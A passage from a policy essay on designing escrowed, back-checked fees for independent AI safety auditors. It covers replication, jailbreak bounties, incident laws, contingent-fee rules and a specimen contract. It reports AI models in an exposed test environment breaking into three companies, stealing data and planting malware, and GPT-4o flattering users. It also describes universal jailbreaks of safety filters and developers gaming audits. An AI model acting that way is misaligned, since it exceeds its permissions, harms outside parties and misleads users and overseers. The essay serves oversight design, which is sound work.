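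| An incident that the law requires developers to report | Days after discovery, which may itself take months | Rarely | The developer first, then an official |
| The developer corrects or withdraws the system | Days to months | Fairly often for ordinary faults | The developer |
| A forecast resolves | The date in the question | Whenever a question falls due | Whoever applies the question's rules |

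The payer controls how often a second team repeats part of an audit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers use such replication. Assessors seldom rerun everything and instead concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a danger threshold. They often discover scoring errors or find that a small change in wording alters the result. But they need a nearly identical version of the model and full notes on the original procedure. Results can also differ because models do not behave the same way every time. If an attack worked in 10 of 200 tries for the first team and 16 of 200 for the second, chance could easily explain the difference. The contract therefore has to define in advance how large a gap counts as a contradiction.

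An auditor who can guess what the second team will test has reason to concentrate on that. A developer could train its model on the first team's questions so that the second team finds nothing. Keeping some test questions private, as SecureBio does when it tests models for biological risks, makes both harder. The second team might exaggerate if it earned more for each contradiction it reported, so it should receive a flat fee.

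Outsiders can find flaws faster than a hired team. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking filters meant to stop its model Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on every forbidden question in the test. In February Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

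An auditor that had certified the filters after the earlier test might not have deserved to lose money. That test covered a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, while the public attacked a more permissive version, so the two results could both be correct. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A trigger based only on whether anyone ever breaks the safeguards would therefore punish careful and careless auditors alike. A better trigger would specify a level of effort, such as a break within 40 hours of expert work.

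Several parties could manipulate this trigger. A developer can ban the accounts of researchers who probe its model. An auditor could bribe a researcher to keep quiet until the period ends, and a rival auditor could pay one to attack the model. A public bounty larger than a typical bribe would reduce the risk that researchers are paid to keep quiet.

### Incidents, corrections and forecasts

State laws already define some serious AI incidents. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents to officials (DLA Piper, 2026). California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

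These deadlines have little effect if nobody notices the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and that months earlier its models had used that access to break into three other companies. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI announced a similar incident. Freedman and Hadfield campaign for independent verification, but it is hard to dispute their main point that the public knows about these failures because the companies chose to disclose them.

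The break-ins might not have counted in California anyway, because most parts of the state's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. California keeps incident reports out of public records, so a contract would need to require the developer to send the escrow agent a copy. A developer could also avoid the trigger by classifying an incident as minor.

Developers correct ordinary faults much more often. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Routine test results had looked good, although some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

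A correction like this is quick and public, but it would be a poor trigger because the developer decides whether to make one. If the auditor loses money whenever the developer admits a fault, a developer that likes its auditor can describe the repair as a routine improvement, much as executives preferred to call accounting errors minor. A developer that gets the forfeited money back can announce a trivial correction to recover part of the fee.

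An assessor can also make a forecast instead of a simple pass. Suppose an evaluator states a 10 percent chance that a second team will break a safeguard within 40 hours. Under the quadratic rule, at $100,000 per unit of penalty, the evaluator loses $81,000 if the team succeeds and $1,000 if it fails. An evaluator who says 90 percent loses $81,000 if the team fails, so the rule penalizes false alarms as well as false passes. Evaluators could still choose easy questions, and a developer could spoil a forecast by repairing the fault before the second test. The payer should therefore write the questions and specify which version of the system they cover.

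### When the system has changed since the audit

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. A four-year escrow could therefore span two dozen releases. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to name the version, the permitted uses, the connected tools, the controls and anything the evaluator did not examine. The finding should not carry over to a new version or a different setting.

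Brundage and colleagues propose adding criteria for a **material change**, meaning one large enough to require a new assessment. Such a change would automatically suspend or downgrade the certificate. They acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on what the criteria should be. Without agreed criteria, an auditor could blame any later failure on the latest small update.

A frozen copy of the audited system would settle many of these disputes. At the time of the audit, the developer would store the exact model, filters and settings in encrypted form, and a third party would keep a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody had altered them. After an incident, investigators could run the same attack on the copy. If the attack fails, a change made after the audit probably created the fault.

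If the attack succeeds, investigators still have to ask whether a careful auditor would have found it. Suppose the audit plan called for ten tries at each type of attack. An attack that works 30 percent of the time would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). One that works 1 percent of the time would have less than a 10 percent chance, so missing it is weak evidence of carelessness. Investigators should also disregard methods that nobody knew at the time of the audit.

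The auditor has a defence if the developer withheld evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The contract should pay the same for that answer as for a pass or a fail, or the auditor will be tempted to guess. The contract could also require a record of what the auditor requested and what the developer refused, to stop auditors from giving that answer to avoid work.

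### What the rules on contingent fees forbid

Any such contract has to comply with rules written to stop clients from buying favourable verdicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main conditions: evaluators must have enough access, computing power and time, and be free to choose their methods and present their results. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 for the principle that payment should not depend on audit results. That principle clearly rules out a higher fee for a pass, but it is less clear whether it rules out holding money in escrow until someone has checked the work. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, so they would need to disclose the escrow.

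Illinois has put a similar rule into law. From 2028, large frontier developers there must have a yearly independent audit that follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. The auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other except payment for the audit, which cannot depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. "Results" most naturally means the audit's findings, not the findings of a later check on the audit.

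American accounting rules are more detailed. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the SEC define a contingent fee in almost the same words. A fee is contingent if the client owes it only when the work produces a specified finding or result, or if the amount otherwise depends on "the finding or result of such service".

A carelessly designed fee could fall under this definition. In the earlier example, the auditor could lose $400,000 only by passing the model, so a regulator could reasonably call the fee contingent. The case for calling it contingent is much weaker if every verdict is checked in the same way and carries a similar risk of loss. Even then, an auditor would be wise to ask for a ruling first.

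The AICPA's ban on contingent fees applies when the accountant also audits or reviews the client's financial statements or does certain related work for it. An accounting firm that audited only a developer's AI might fall outside the ban, though other independence rules would still apply. The SEC bars accountants from taking contingent fees for any service to a company whose accounts they audit. These rules matter because accountants are entering the field. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the insurance firm AIUC that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

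Both accounting rules make an exception for fees fixed by courts or other public authorities. The case for applying this exception would be strongest if a regulator set the amounts and release conditions itself, and weaker for a private pool set up by developers.

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify some high-risk AI products, though not general-purpose models. Under the EU's model rules for such organisations, the pay of managers and assessment staff must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. This prohibits a bonus for each certificate, but not one based on the quality of the work. The rule does not cover the fees these organisations charge customers.

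California's rules on conflicts of interest could prove stricter than those on fees. SB 813 failed at first, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and AB 1405 in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 lets the state approve verifiers, though developers need not use them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars them from audits in which they have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity, according to CalMatters. An auditor whose pay depends on a developer having no incidents for four years arguably has such an interest. A contract that ties pay only to the auditor's own work would be easier to defend. AB 1405 also requires auditors to sign a statement that they followed its rules, and a finding that the statement was false would be a clear trigger.

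Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for favourable results or for finding more failures, but would make them redo unsupported conclusions at their own expense. An evaluator's earnings would then depend on whether its conclusions were supported, so even a strict ban on verdict-contingent pay can allow some outcome-contingent pay.

### Silence, access and scarce staff

Anyone who can take money back may use that power for other purposes. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about $1.7 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then said OpenAI had never taken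 back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

OpenAI's threat gave people a reason to stay silent even though the company never carried it out. An auditor with $400,000 in escrow could face similar pressure if the developer decided what counted as a breach. The contract should list every trigger, let someone neutral decide whether one has occurred, and state that publishing a finding or warning a regulator can never cost the auditor money.

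According to research that Adan and colleagues cite, developers can exert stronger pressure by controlling access to their models, and this can affect evaluators' findings even without censorship. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to a developer's staff. METR once had little protection against pressure from developers. It did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, without a right to publish or enough access for a proper evaluation, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

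No release condition can make up for this, but legal rights of access would help. Under draft EU rules, these rights would cover model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). A second assessor with such rights could check an audit without relying on the developer's goodwill.

There are also too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor that earned all its fees in equal shares from five frontier developers would get 20 percent from each, which exceeds both limits. Many of the best candidates also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but let others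 on the team keep theirs if they disclose them. A second assessor from the same small circle may share the first one's blind spots or want to protect a friend.

Putting evaluators' own pay at risk could make the shortage worse, since developers can offer them secure salaries. The law also limits what employers can recover. California, for example, forbids them to take back wages they have already paid, so an audit firm there would have to rely on bonuses that staff have not yet earned. Government evaluators work under public pay scales, and US federal law bars officials from taking outside pay for their official work. A government institute could instead check a sample of its evaluators' reports and use the results in promotion decisions.

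### A specimen contract

The contract below is an illustration with invented figures. It uses the $1 million fee from the earlier examples and makes the at-risk pay depend on the auditor's work rather than on everything the model does later.

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Payer | A pooled industry fund with a neutral administrator, who also chooses the auditor |
| Base fee | $600,000, in instalments as the work proceeds |
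| Escrow | $400,000, which earns interest for the auditor |
| Verdict | The same pay for a pass, a fail or "not enough evidence" |
| Back-check | A lottery after the report, with a 75 percent chance of selection |
| Loss of $400,000 | The auditor reported tests it did not run or hid results |
| Loss of $100,000 | A second team breaks an approved safeguard within 40 hours by a method already public at the time of the audit, or cannot reproduce a fault the auditor reported |
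| Dispute panel | Three experts with no ties to either side, who decide within 60 days |
| Cap | The auditor can lose no more than $400,000 unless a court finds fraud |
| Release date | January 2028, one year after the report |
| Forfeited money | Pays for further tests and never returns to the developer |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a pool and suggests the Frontier Model Forum's members provide the initial funding. Because the Forum belongs to the developers, it should not also choose auditors or judge disputes. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund, with a protected reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.

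In the back-check, the second team first compares the auditor's logs with the developer's record of queries received. An auditor could use AI to invent convincing logs but could not easily alter the record on the developer's servers. The team then tests the frozen copy.

Suppose this inspection exposes a careless auditor 80 percent of the time and wrongly accuses a careful one 2 percent of the time. If the logs raise no concern, the second test contradicts a careless auditor 20 percent of the time and a careful one 5 percent of the time. The expected losses are:

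- careless work: 0.75 × (0.80 × $400,000 + 0.20 × 0.20 × $100,000) = $243,000
- careful work: 0.75 × (0.02 × $400,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $100,000) = about $9,700

Working carefully saves the auditor about $233,000, or $217,000 in today's money at the interest rates used earlier, which is slightly more than the $200,000 that careful work costs. The stake can be far smaller than in the earlier calculations because the main check is for missing work, which is easier to detect than a rare fault. But if inspection exposed careless auditors less than about 74 percent of the time, careful work would no longer be worthwhile for an auditor motivated only by money.

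The payer would also have to cover a careful auditor's expected losses and the cost of waiting, a total of about $38,000. Back-checks would add an average of $112,500 per audit if each one cost $150,000. An auditor that could not pay its staff out of $600,000 would need a loan.

Suppose the auditor passes a model whose safeguards against cyberattacks are weak. The lottery selects the audit, and the second team gets past the safeguards in 12 hours with a method published in 2026. If the logs show that the auditor ran every agreed test, it loses $100,000 and ends with $900,000. If it skipped a third of them, it loses the whole escrow and ends with $600,000. The lottery has a one in four chance of not selecting this audit, in which case the auditor loses nothing for the false pass unless an incident occurs before January 2028.

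Suppose the auditor wrongly reports that the model can take over a company's network without help, and the developer shelves the model. The second team can still test the frozen copy, and if the team cannot reproduce the attack, the auditor loses $100,000. This only partly solves the problem of false alarms, because the contract has no penalty for exaggerating a fault that is real but too minor to justify shelving the model.

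An incident before the release date does not in itself cost the auditor money, but it makes a back-check compulsory. Suppose criminals use the model to attack a hospital in October 2027. The developer blames the audit, and the auditor replies that the developer relaxed a filter in June. The panel orders 200 tries of the attack on the frozen copy. If it works twice, a careful auditor would probably have missed it in the ten tries the plan required, so the auditor keeps its money, provided its logs are in order. If it works 60 times, the panel checks whether the auditor made those ten tries. The auditor loses $400,000 if it skipped them but reported them as complete. If it made them and was unlucky, it loses at most $100,000, and only if the criminals' method was already public at the time of the audit.

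If the developer refused to produce the copy, the panel would report the refusal to the regulator and, if the logs were in order, release the escrow. If the attack came in January 2030, as in the first example, the auditor would already have its money, and only proof of fraud could reopen the case.
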